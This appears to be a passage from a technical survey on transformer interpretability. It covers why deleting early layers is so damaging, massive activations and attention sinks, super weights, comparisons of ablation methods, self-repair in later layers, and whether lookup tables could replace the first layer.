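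Suppose that the embedding has length 1 and the first layer adds a vector of length 3 at a right angle to it. The sum has a cosine similarity of 1/√10, or 0.32, with the embedding, so removing the first layer turns the second layer's input by 72 degrees. If a late layer adds a vector of length 3 at a right angle to a residual stream of length 100, the cosine similarity is 100/√10,009, or 0.9996, and removing that layer turns the next layer's input by less than 2 degrees. These angles don't depend on what the added vector represents.

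Some evidence from GPT-2 Small fits this account. McDougall's team subtracted the token embedding just after the first MLP, and the loss did not rise. We would expect this if the first layer's output were much larger than the embedding, but it could also happen if later layers ignored the directions the embedding uses, however large the embedding was.

The largest measured change in length affects only a few tokens. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that all tokens in Qwen3-4B have activations of comparable size until layer 7, where those of the first token grow several hundred times. The length of that token's vector then stays roughly constant through the middle of the network. Later layers can hardly change the stream's direction at that position. For example, an addition 1 per cent as long as the stream turns it by at most 0.6 degrees. Most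 other positions have no such jump, so scale can matter there only through the more gradual lengthening of the stream.

The deletion experiments don't show the fairly steady decline in damage with depth that we would expect if scale were the whole explanation. In Pythia 6.9B, the second layer is as expendable as the twentieth. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the seventh layer raises perplexity three times as much as deleting the second. Scale may help explain why the first layer stands out, since that layer adds to the residual stream when its norm is smallest, but it doesn't explain why a particular later layer would be critical.

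### How early layers write massive activations

The jump at the first token is a massive activation, an extremely large value in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these values, which they also call spikes, through Llama and Qwen models. They count attention and the MLP as separate blocks, so each layer has two. One or two early blocks write the spike. It then persists because later blocks only add to the stream, and their additions to the same coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel the spike by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

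In Llama 2 7B, the block that writes the spike is an MLP. For each of its neurons, the MLP computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one of them through a function called SiLU, and multiplies the results. At the tokens where spikes arise, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged. The output is then a sum of products of linear functions, so the value at coordinate k is a quadratic function of the normalized input h:

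output(k) ≈ hᵀ S(k) h

S(k) is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the MLP's weights. For the coordinates that spike, one eigenvalue of this matrix, λ(k), is far larger than the rest. If s is the corresponding eigenvector, with length 1, and θ is the angle between s and h, the formula becomes:

output(k) ≈ λ(k) × (s · h)² = λ(k) × d × cos²θ

The MLP therefore amplifies one direction. Because the cosine is squared, an input with a cosine of 0.9 to s produces an output 81 times as large as one with a cosine of 0.1. The coordinates that spike share nearly the same s, so they spike together and in almost fixed proportions.

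Whether a token spikes depends mostly on its position. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear function to it in every text, and this function moves it toward s. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each item in the vocabulary in first position, more than 98 per cent spiked in each of seven models. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. Periods and line breaks can also spike later in a text because in some early heads they attend mostly to themselves, much as the first token must.

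Shi, Wang and colleagues give a slightly different account of Qwen3-4B, in which the normalization just before the MLP also favours the first token. The normalization's learned weights are largest on the coordinates where that token's vector is already concentrated. They examined the two parts separately and found that the MLP was the main cause of the spike and the normalization controlled the spike's size.

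### How a massive activation becomes an attention sink

The next normalization step shrinks the spike but also erases most of what distinguishes one spiking token from another. Take two tokens with four coordinates each, (1000, 500, 2, −1) and (1000, 500, −3, 4). RMSNorm turns them into approximately:

(1.789, 0.894, 0.004, −0.002) and (1.789, 0.894, −0.005, 0.007)

The tokens differed only in their last two coordinates, which are now close to zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the vectors of different spiking tokens varied before the MLP that writes the spike but had cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

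An attention head weights each token it can attend to by comparing a key computed from that token with a query computed from the current one. Because the spiking token's normalized vector is almost the same in every text, its key is too, so a head can learn queries that score high against that key whatever the text. This makes the token an attention sink, which receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning. In Qwen3-4B, the sinks begin in the layer just after the one that creates the spike.

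Sinks are useful because a head's attention weights must add up to 1. A head that attends to apostrophes, for instance, must still put that weight somewhere when there aren't any. Putting it on a sink that contributes almost nothing effectively turns the head off.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues compare the constant vector to a set of extra parameters, since it is the same for every text. If an early block stopped writing it, many later heads could simultaneously lose their way of switching off, even though the vector carries almost no information about the text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Mingjie Sun and colleagues in which zeroing only the largest few of these values made the model collapse.

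But later layers don't need the signal to be exact. Shi, Wang and colleagues weakened the sinks in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B by masking some coordinates of the attention input, with no further training. Scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. A model that collapses without a massive activation may tolerate a moderately weaker sink, or even benefit from one.

### Where the spike arises

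For five of the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied, their block numbers convert to these layers:

| Model | Layers | Spike written by | Spike cancelled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | MLP of layer 2 | MLP of layer 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | MLPs of layers 4 and 5 | MLP of layer 27, attention of layer 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | MLP of layer 5 | MLPs of layers 45 to 47, attention of layer 48 |
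| Qwen3 8B | 36 | MLP of layer 7 | MLPs of layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | MLP of layer 7 | attention of layer 40 |

None of the five models writes its spike in the first layer, so massive activations can't by themselves explain why that layer matters so much. The first layer could still contribute indirectly, because the spike forms only if the first token's vector lines up with s when it reaches the right MLP, and deleting the first layer changes that vector. To test this, researchers could delete the first layer, write the usual spike back into the stream by hand, and measure how much of the model's performance returns, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues didn't run this test.

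The table suggests why Garcia found the seventh layer of Qwen3-8B to be critical, since the model writes its massive activation there. This doesn't prove that losing the massive activation causes the damage, because the layer may also do other work.

Deleting the seventh layer less than doubles the perplexity, which suggests a limit on how much damage losing the spike can do. If the deletion removes the spike, that increase includes the harm from losing both the spike and everything else the layer computes. Deleting the first layer usually does far more harm. The argument would fail if a later layer produced a replacement spike, which nobody seems to have checked in this model.

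In Llama 2 7B, the MLP that writes the spike is also the one that Busigin and Pinter found combining "po" and "or" into "poor". Deleting the second layer therefore removes both the spike and part of the process that joins fragments into words, and a rise in perplexity doesn't show which loss matters more. Researchers could separate the two effects by position, because the spike appears mainly at the first token and the joining happens at the last fragment of a word. They could remove the MLP's output only at the first token, then only at the other tokens, and compare the damage.

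### GPT-2 builds its sink in the first layer

GPT-2 is different because its first layer does help create the sink. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel studied the smallest version. They defined an effective positional encoding for each position i, based on the model's learned position vector p(i):

E(i) = p(i) + MLP₁(p(i))

MLP₁ is the first layer's MLP. E(1), the value of E at the first position, has massive activations in a few coordinates. GPT-2's queries contain a learned bias b, which adds b · key(j) to the score for attending to token j, whichever token is attending. In later layers, this term gives the most weight to the coordinates where E(1) is very large, so tokens throughout the text attend strongly to the first one.

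To check that these parts cause the sink, Ran-Milo and colleagues altered them one at a time on 300 samples of ordinary text, mathematics and code. Each sample had 40 tokens. They measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of a sample paid to the first token, in the fourth to eleventh of the model's 12 layers:

| Change to the model | Average attention to the first token |
|---|---|
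| None | 0.563 |
| Give the first token the second token's position vector | 0.017 |
| Swap E(1) and E(2) after the first MLP | 0.035 |
| Swap p(1) and p(2) after the first MLP | 0.557 |
| Zero the first token's embedding but keep its position vector | 0.561 |
| Zero the query biases | 0.251 |
| Skip all the MLPs | 0.283 |

The sink depends on the first token's position and hardly at all on which token it is. The two swaps also show that later layers rely on the position signal as processed by the MLP, since swapping the raw position vectors made almost no difference.

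This is the best evidence that a first layer can supply a simple signal that much of the network depends on. E(i) is a fixed vector for each position, regardless of the text. It closely approximates what the first MLP does with position information at the start of the text, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. For the whole first layer, including attention and normalization, the median similarity is 0.76.

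But even skipping all 12 MLPs removed only about half of the attention to the first token. Ran-Milo and colleagues skipped them all because the later MLPs process position similarly but more weakly, so they might partly make up for the loss of the first. The experiments also measured attention, not prediction loss, so they don't show how much of GPT-2's collapse without its first layer comes from a weaker sink and how much from losing information about the tokens themselves.

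### Super weights

Some massive activations depend on a handful of individual weights, which Yu and colleagues named super weights in 2024. Removing just one can raise perplexity by orders of magnitude. They found these weights by running a model once, looking for spikes in the activations, and tracing the spikes to unusually large weights in the down-projection, the matrix that produces the MLP's output.

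Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment in July 2026. For five models, they used the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified and set them to zero. They then measured perplexity on WikiText-2 and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with four possible answers:

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before and after | ARC-Easy before and after |
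|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

After losing two of its 7 billion weights, OLMo-7B predicted ordinary text about as badly as if it were guessing at random among 42,000 tokens. But it still answered 60.5 per cent of the science questions correctly, when guessing would give 25, so it had kept much of the knowledge it needed for the test. The other four models did much worse on these questions, and three of them fell almost to the level of guessing.

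In five more models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, Subramanian and colleagues removed two of the largest down-projection weights instead. Perplexity and accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that the damage doesn't occur in all language models, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because they chose the weights by size and not by whether they caused spikes. Llama-3.1-8B is closely related to Llama 3 8B, where removing three weights was disastrous, so they may have removed the wrong ones. The result does show that a large weight isn't necessarily critical. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B were bigger than those in OLMo-1B, yet removing two of Qwen's had almost no effect.

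A further experiment suggests that the rest of the network is closely adapted to these weights. Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned only the top 4,096 super weights of OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy, and accuracy fell from about 61 per cent to 26 per cent. When they trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices, accuracy rose to 64 per cent, but they ran this comparison only once.

Super weights also help explain why compression can be so harmful near the start of a model. Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (*Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*, 2026) compressed Llama 2 7B one layer at a time, replacing its weight matrices with products of smaller ones. This preserves the broad pattern of a matrix but tends to lose isolated entries. The earliest layers were the most fragile, and compression near the layer containing the super weight raised perplexity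 even more than pruning a layer did. That layer, labelled 1, is probably the second, where the model produces its spike.

A badly distorted layer can therefore be worse than a missing one, seemingly because its output shifts the inputs to later layers further from those they were trained on. If the damage came only from losing what the layer computes, a rough approximation should do at least as well as no layer at all.

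According to Zagitov and colleagues, restoring the super weight alone probably wouldn't repair a compressed layer. A standard low-rank approximation needed a rank of at least 1,500, out of a possible 4,096, to recover this one weight, and nearly the full rank to recover all the weights that mattered for the activations. They found a similar pattern in a much later layer with no known super weight, so some of the fragility under compression is unrelated to massive activations.

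Zagitov and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Su and colleagues about Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts per layer. Removing three particular experts from layers labelled 1 to 3 raised the model's perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, while removing randomly chosen experts had a negligible effect. A few experts in the early layers can therefore matter far more than most of the others.

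### Whether models need massive activations and sinks

A model trained without a signal might not need it, even if other trained models can't work without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, mostly on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

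| Design or training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function on each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

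The second and third designs have sinks without very large spikes, so a sink doesn't require a massive activation. Training only on later positions produces much larger spikes but far fewer sinks.

The gated model has little of either. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number computed from the current token's vector, so the head can switch off without needing a sink. Gates that don't depend on the input left the sinks largely in place. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks make up for the lack of an adjustable gate and help heads concentrate on nearby tokens by ignoring distant ones.

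These results show that a model can predict text equally well without massive activations or many sinks. The comparison uses only perplexity, which can miss differences in arithmetic and other tasks, so the model could still do worse at those.

On the other side of the dispute, *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. Each input in the proof starts with a special first token, followed by tokens with random content, one of which is marked as a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens after the first, up to and including the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zero. Some heads in real models behave similarly. For example, one head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

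For a model with a single attention layer, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Softmax, the function that standard attention uses to compute its weights, makes them add up to 1. The model therefore can't ignore every token.
2. If it gives weight to ordinary tokens when there is no trigger, their random content shows up in the output. A weight of 0.4 on a token with the value (1, −2) contributes (0.4, −0.8) where the answer should be zero.
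3. The model could avoid this by mapping the content of ordinary tokens to zero, but then it couldn't compute their average at the trigger.
4. It must therefore put almost all its weight on the first token, which has no content and can contribute zero.

More precisely, for any small ε and δ, every such model with a low enough error will, with probability at least 1 − δ, put at least 1 − ε of its attention on the first token at all positions other than the trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also proves that attention based on ReLU, whose weights don't have to add up to 1, can solve the task perfectly without attending to the first token.

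The proof and the training experiments are compatible. The proof applies to softmax attention without a gate, and Ran-Milo acknowledges that gated models can avoid sinks. The proof also covers only sinks and doesn't require massive activations. Heads need some way to switch off, and using a sink is one way to do it.

Vemula argues that massive activations are functional too, based on models with 160 million and 290 million parameters. These models had two residual streams, one for intermediate work and a protected one from which the model read its final answer. Outliers appeared even in the protected stream, which would not be expected if massive activations arise only because one stream has to serve both purposes. In the larger model, the most prominent coordinate of the protected stream was 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average. When Vemula penalized the model for writing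 to this stream often, the ratio rose to 4.7.

This is weaker evidence that the outliers serve a function than it first appears. The standard model's main outlier was 1.01 times as large at the first token as on average, so it wasn't concentrated there, and the protected stream can't simply have rebuilt it. The protected stream's outlier was also much smaller relative to the other coordinates, at 7 times the median compared with 28 in the standard model. Normalizing the standard model's queries and keys reduced that 28 to 6.8 with no meaningful loss in perplexity, and left a main outlier only 0.13 times as large at the first token as on average. Outliers may therefore return in many designs without being necessary in all of them.

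A trained model, though, can't switch to a different design when researchers remove one of its signals. Llama 3 8B could have learned to predict text well without super weights, but its later layers adapted to the activations those weights produce, and setting three of the super weights to zero makes its perplexity infinite.

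## Whether the damage from removing a layer measures how complex it is

Removing a few super weights can be enough to ruin a model, so a model can collapse without losing anything complicated. Those weights might be exceptions, but an example with two invented layers shows that the damage from removing a whole layer needn't depend on how complex the layer is either.

### A rotation and a store of facts

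Imagine a model whose residual stream has only two coordinates and whose vocabulary is "east", "north", "west" and "south". Each text puts one of four vectors in the stream: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) or (0, −1). A layer rotates that vector by 90 degrees, and the model predicts the word whose direction matches the result. The whole layer is one small matrix:

(x, y) → (−y, x)

If we delete this layer, the stream stays at (1, 0) when it should become (0, 1), and the model predicts "east" instead of "north". The same kind of error occurs for the other three inputs, so every prediction is wrong.

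Suppose a layer in an ordinary language model stores 10,000 facts, each picking out one of about 1,000 possible answers, and the model needs one of these facts on 1 per cent of tokens. Removing the layer raises the loss on those tokens by 3 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), which makes the right token about 20 times less probable. Averaged over all tokens, the loss rises by only 0.03 nats, which multiplies perplexity by e^0.03, an increase of about 3 per cent.

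Ranking the two layers by damage therefore puts a matrix of four numbers far above a store of 10,000 facts.

### Four properties of a layer

People who call a layer important or complex may have any of four properties in mind. Necessity is how much worse the model predicts without the layer's output. Stored information is how many bits it would take to write down what the layer has learned. Difficulty of description is how long an explanation must be before someone can use it to predict the layer's output on new inputs. Fragility is how quickly predictions get worse as errors in that output grow. Each calls for a different experiment:

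| Property | Experiment | Rotation layer | Fact layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Replace the output with the least harmful constant and measure the loss | Very high | Low on average, high on 1% of tokens |
| Stored information | Compress the weights as far as possible without changing the output | Four small numbers | About 100,000 bits |
| Difficulty of description | Look for the shortest rule that predicts the output on new inputs | One line | A simple format and a long list |
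| Fragility | Add growing errors to the output and track the loss | Low, since errors under 45 degrees don't change the top prediction | Depends on how later layers read the facts |

The rotation layer is necessary but not fragile, while a super weight can be both necessary and fragile. A layer can also store a lot of information and still be easy to describe. If the first layer held a separate entry for each of 50,000 tokens, it would contain far more information than the rotation layer, but "it looks up the token" might describe it adequately.

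The two invented layers also differ in how much the model must relearn after each is removed. Rotating the four directions that stand for the words is enough to repair the model that lost its rotation, and this requires no new knowledge. The model that lost its facts would have to learn all 10,000 again.

### Lost information and false information

The damage from removing a layer is an imperfect measure even of how necessary that layer is. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's output. The model loses the information in the original output, and the replacement may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers may then process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

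In one example, a classifier has two possible inputs with opposite labels, and a single component distinguishes them. A model that had lost this information should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. But if researchers replace the component's output with its output for the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The original information is missing in both cases, so the difference in loss comes entirely from what replaced it.

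Setting a value to zero can also give later layers false information. Belrose and colleagues note that a direction in the stream may have a large value that hardly varies between texts, which later computation uses as a built-in bias. If that value is always between 9.9 and 10.1, setting it to 0 could ruin the predictions, while setting it to 10 would change almost nothing. So when they tested what particular directions do, they replaced the value along each direction with its average. But in their layer deletion experiment they removed each layer's output completely, so the collapse without the first layer could be partly due to losing such a bias.

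An off-distribution input isn't always harmful. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed that common interventions often push a model's internal states outside their natural range. They distinguished harmless shifts from "pernicious" ones, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains. A shift is harmless if later layers ignore the directions in which it occurs, and pernicious if it activates pathways that the model doesn't normally use, which can produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. In a real network, researchers have no ground truth for determining which interventions succeed for the right reason.

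Deleting a layer changes the next layer's input, but the size of that change isn't enough to predict the damage. Later layers respond strongly to changes in some directions and not at all to changes in others, so a small change may do more damage than a large one.

### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Researchers can remove a component's information without setting its output to zero. Let A(x) be the component's normal output on input x, X another input drawn at random, and M(x, a) the model's prediction when the output is set to a. The four main choices of a are:

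- zero ablation: a = 0
- mean ablation: a = average of A(X)
- resample ablation: a = A(X)
- optimal ablation: a = the constant that minimizes the average KL divergence between M(X, a) and the intact model's prediction

Suppose a component outputs (10, 1) on half of inputs and (10, −1) on the rest. Zero ablation replaces both with (0, 0), which removes the constant 10 along with the informative second coordinate. Mean ablation replaces both with (10, 0), which keeps the 10. Resample ablation picks one of the two normal outputs at random, which looks natural but is wrong half the time. Optimal ablation starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent, and it can end at a different vector because later layers aren't linear.

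No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the optimal constant. The average damage from a random replacement is a weighted average of the damage from each value it might take, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best single value. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond that minimum to spoofing.

They compared these methods on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They ablated each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs in turn:

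| Method | Average damage (KL divergence) | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of this method's, for the median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, about 89 per cent of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable and came from using zero as the replacement. Zero ablation also gave the least trustworthy ranking of components. Li and Janson compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same prompt with different names, and so disturbs little else. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

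These figures don't show how much of the damage from removing the first layer is avoidable, because they pool attention heads and MLPs from all depths and come from one narrow task. Li and Janson also left the output unchanged at the padding token that starts each prompt. That token can serve as an attention sink, and ordinary layer deletion changes the output there too.

Lad and colleagues used only zero ablation in their layer experiments, choosing it over mean ablation for consistency with their layer swaps. As a result, they can't tell whether the damage comes from losing a constant the layer normally adds or from losing information about the text.

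Li and Janson also compared two ways of removing information, random noise and an optimized constant, in an experiment that included early layers. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, prompts about facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They used each method to corrupt the embeddings of the subject, here "Eiffel Tower", then restored the normal output of a few layers and measured how much the right answer's probability recovered. The noise lowered the right answer's probability from 30.6 to 12.3 per cent on average, and the constant lowered it to 8.7 per cent.

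Li and Janson restored nine neighbouring attention layers at a time at the subject's tokens. This had small effects across roughly the first 31 layers when the corruption was noise, but large effects around the first six layers and around the 26th to 31st when it was the constant. Early attention therefore seems to carry information about the subject that affects the answer, although restoring nine layers together can't show how much of it comes from the first layer.

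The damage from optimal ablation doesn't measure complexity either. In the rotation example, suppose the model scores each word by the dot product of its direction with the stream. Then, by symmetry, no constant output gives a lower average loss than zero, because a shift toward one word makes the others less likely. Optimal ablation would therefore do as much damage as removing the layer, even though the layer consists of only four numbers.

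### How later layers compensate

Damage can also understate what a layer normally does, because later components may make up for its absence. The 2023 paper "The Hydra Effect" named this compensation and measured it by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to a token's score. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the component and let everything after it respond. If a layer directly adds 1.0 to the right token's score, but removing the layer lowers that score by only 0.3, later components have made up the other 0.7.

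*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied resample ablation to the attention and MLP parts of Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model, on 1,209 prompts about facts. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later components restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. A later attention layer sometimes compensated by increasing its contribution to the same token, and late MLPs that normally lower the top token's score compensated by lowering it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so compensation doesn't require training with parts disabled.

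Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to individual heads and ordinary text in several model families. Self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that the model sometimes predicted better without a head that had been helping. Some of the repair came from particular MLP neurons. Others came from the final normalization step, which no one would call a backup. The change in a token's score after removing a last-layer head is:

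change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

S and S′ are the factors by which normalization divides the stream before and after the ablation. Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ablation shortens the stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling alone offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, normalization's average contribution is around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, but they treat this only as a rough guide.

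The type of ablation matters here too. Zero ablation of one last-layer head in Pythia 160M shortened the final residual stream vector on all of the tokens where the head contributed most. Mean ablation did so on 98.75 per cent of them and resample ablation on 90.66 per cent. Zero ablation of another last-layer head sometimes raised the score of the right token, even though the head had been adding to that score. The researchers recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalization factors fixed, to keep a model closer to its normal states.

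Later work disagrees about how far self-repair is a response to damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) supports the idea that particular heads have their own backups. It compares removing three heads known to matter for a task with removing each of 16 other sets of three, picked from 5,000 because they did similar damage. The known backups contributed more only when the original three heads were removed, so the response depended on which heads were missing and not just on how much the predictions changed. About 80 per cent of that increase remained when normalization was held fixed.

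*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) instead attributes some apparent repair to opposition already present in the intact model. If one head adds 1.0 to a score and a later head responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The later head looks like a backup, but it was already offsetting the first head before the ablation. The paper also treats each ablation as a dose and finds that zero and mean ablation give different doses to the same component.

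Whichever explanation is right, a deep layer may contribute a lot in the intact model even if deleting it does little damage. Its small total effect shows only that the model can predict reasonably well without it. Some expendable layers, though, may simply add little to the predictions.

### Why the first layer is hard to compensate for

How well later layers can compensate for a deleted layer depends on what remains in the residual stream. If researchers delete the 20th layer of a 32-layer model, the 21st still receives the embedding and the outputs of 19 layers. If they delete the first, the second receives only the embedding. Every later layer then builds on what the second computes from that input, including any layer that might otherwise have acted as a backup.

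The Hydra measurements fit this account. Ablating early layers in Chinchilla 7B had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so nearly all the damage came through the layers that followed. This also limits what we can learn about early layers from the self-repair figures, because those figures measure how well later components replace a direct contribution to a token's score, and early layers make almost none.

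Some basic operations may also have no backups. Rushing and Nanda observed, though only anecdotally, that later components don't seem to make up for the loss of heads that attend to the previous token. They suggest this may be because such heads are expected to do the same basic task on every prompt. Outside language models, *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) tested TabPFN models, which make predictions from tables of data, and found that performance typically didn't recover after an intervention on an early layer.

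If later components can partly compensate for the loss of a deep layer but not for the loss of the first, the difference in damage exaggerates the difference in what the layers contribute. Suppose removing either of two layers would do equal harm without compensation. If later components undo about two thirds of the harm for one layer and none for the other, the measured damage will differ by a factor of three. Compensation of that size can't by itself explain a rise in perplexity from 10 to tens of thousands, but it can change the ranking of layers whose effects are closer.

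### What large damage does support

People who think early layers are worth interpreting can point to the damage from removing them. Removing a layer does no damage if nothing uses its output, and removing the first layer ruins nearly every prediction in most models tested. Its output must therefore carry something that later layers use on most tokens. Even if zeroing exaggerates the damage, researchers who want to know what the rest of the network depends on have a strong reason to study that layer.

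McGrath and colleagues' experiment on Chinchilla 7B gives this reply some further support, because it used resample ablation. This replaced each ablated output with one from another prompt, so the replacement had a normal size and contained any constant that the layer always adds. Ablations in early layers still had large total effects, which the loss of a fixed signal can't explain. At least some early layers must therefore produce output that varies with the text and that later layers use. The experiment doesn't separate the damage caused by losing the original information from the damage caused by inserting information from other prompts. It also tested attention and MLP parts separately, not a whole first layer.

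A collapse after removing the first layer is good evidence that the model uses that layer, but weak evidence that the layer's computation is complex. As an invented example, suppose that removing the first layer causes a collapse in 95 per cent of cases where it performs a complex computation and in 90 per cent of cases where it only changes coordinates. Observing a collapse would then raise the odds of a complex computation by a factor of only 1.06.

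The size of the damage does rule out some explanations of the collapse. Suppose that losing the 10,000 facts in the invented layer raised the loss by 10 nats instead of 3 on each token that needed one. Average loss would still rise by only 0.1 nats, and perplexity by about 11 per cent, so losing rarely used facts can't explain a collapse on ordinary text. The cause must be something the model uses on most tokens, such as a change of coordinates, a fixed signal or a table with an entry for every token. Such a table would hold far more information than the four numbers of a rotation, but deleting either could ruin every prediction.

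## Whether a simple substitute can stand in for the early layers

If the first layer only converts tokens into a form that later layers can read, something much simpler should be able to take its place. Researchers could delete the layer, add a substitute's output to the residual stream instead, and measure how much of the lost performance returns:

share recovered = (loss after deletion − loss with the substitute) / (loss after deletion − loss of the intact model)

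Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0, deleting the early layers raises it to 10.0, and a substitute brings it down to 2.8. The substitute has reversed 7.2 of the 8.0 increase, or 90 per cent, but the model's perplexity is still 2.2 times that of the intact model. When deletion is catastrophic, even a poor substitute can reverse a high share of the increase in loss.

The best constant output is a fairer baseline than deletion, because a substitute can beat deletion just by restoring a fixed offset, and we learn nothing from that about what the layer computes from the text. If the best constant gave a loss of 6.0, the substitute would have closed 3.2 of the remaining 4.0 gap to the intact model, or 80 per cent.

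How simple a substitute is depends on what we count. For GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 coordinates, the obvious candidates compare as follows, leaving token positions aside:

| Substitute for the first layer | What its output depends on | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| One constant vector | Nothing | 768 |
| Linear map of the embedding | Current token | 0.6 million |
| Table with an entry per token | Current token | 39 million |
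| Table with an entry per pair of tokens | Last two tokens | 1.9 trillion |

The layer has about 7 million weights, so the table with an entry per token would be more than five times as large as the layer. If the table worked, that would show that the layer ignores context, but not that it stores little. A linear map that worked would be evidence that the layer both ignores context and stores little.

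### Where a table is exact

A lookup table can replace part of the first layer with no loss. In models that encode position with RoPE, the first layer's input is just the token embedding, so any step that comes before tokens interact gives the same result every time a token appears. *Transformer tricks* (Graef, 2024) proposes computing these results once and looking them up afterward. In Llama, the table can hold the first layer's query, key and value vectors, computed before RoPE is applied. This speeds up a 32-layer model by at most 3 per cent, since it affects only one layer.

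*Sharp Models on Dull Hardware* applied the idea to a translation network in 2017, before today's language models. Storing results for only the 8,000 most frequent words covered more than 95 per cent of tokens. According to the paper, the method works only for the first hidden layer, because only that layer's inputs come from a fixed list.

In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP's output depends only on the current token and the table can cover all of it. Lad and colleagues' statement that the first layer is only a function of the current token is exactly true for the MLP half of Pythia's first layer. In GPT-2 and Llama, the MLP runs after attention, so even the MLP's output can depend on earlier tokens.

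How wrong the statement is for the whole first layer depends on how much information its attention brings in from other tokens.

### Shortening the context

The fifth post in Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding* series comes close to measuring this. The team suspected that early layers, roughly the first 10 to 20 per cent, process only nearby text, and that information from more than about ten tokens back arrives in later layers. They ran the model on ordinary passages from the Pile and recorded the residual stream at a token. Then they kept only the last few tokens, ran the model again, and compared the two streams at each layer.

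They subtracted the average stream over all tokens before computing cosine similarity, because a large shared component makes any two vectors look alike. Suppose the average is (10, 0), the full passage gives (11, 1) and the shortened one gives (11, −1). The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 0.98. Subtracting the average leaves (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose similarity is zero.

With five tokens of context, the streams matched much better in early layers than in later ones. The similarity fell gradually from the first layer to about the eleventh, then levelled off, apart from a rise at the last layer. But it was below 1 even in the early layers, and ten tokens of context usually didn't bring it close to 1. The team describe this as a soft specialization in local text.

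Five tokens gave a much higher similarity than the current token with a start marker, even just after the first layer. If early streams matched only because each layer changes the stream a little, the current token alone should have matched almost as well. The first layer therefore already uses nearby tokens, and a table indexed by the current token alone would miss some of what it does.

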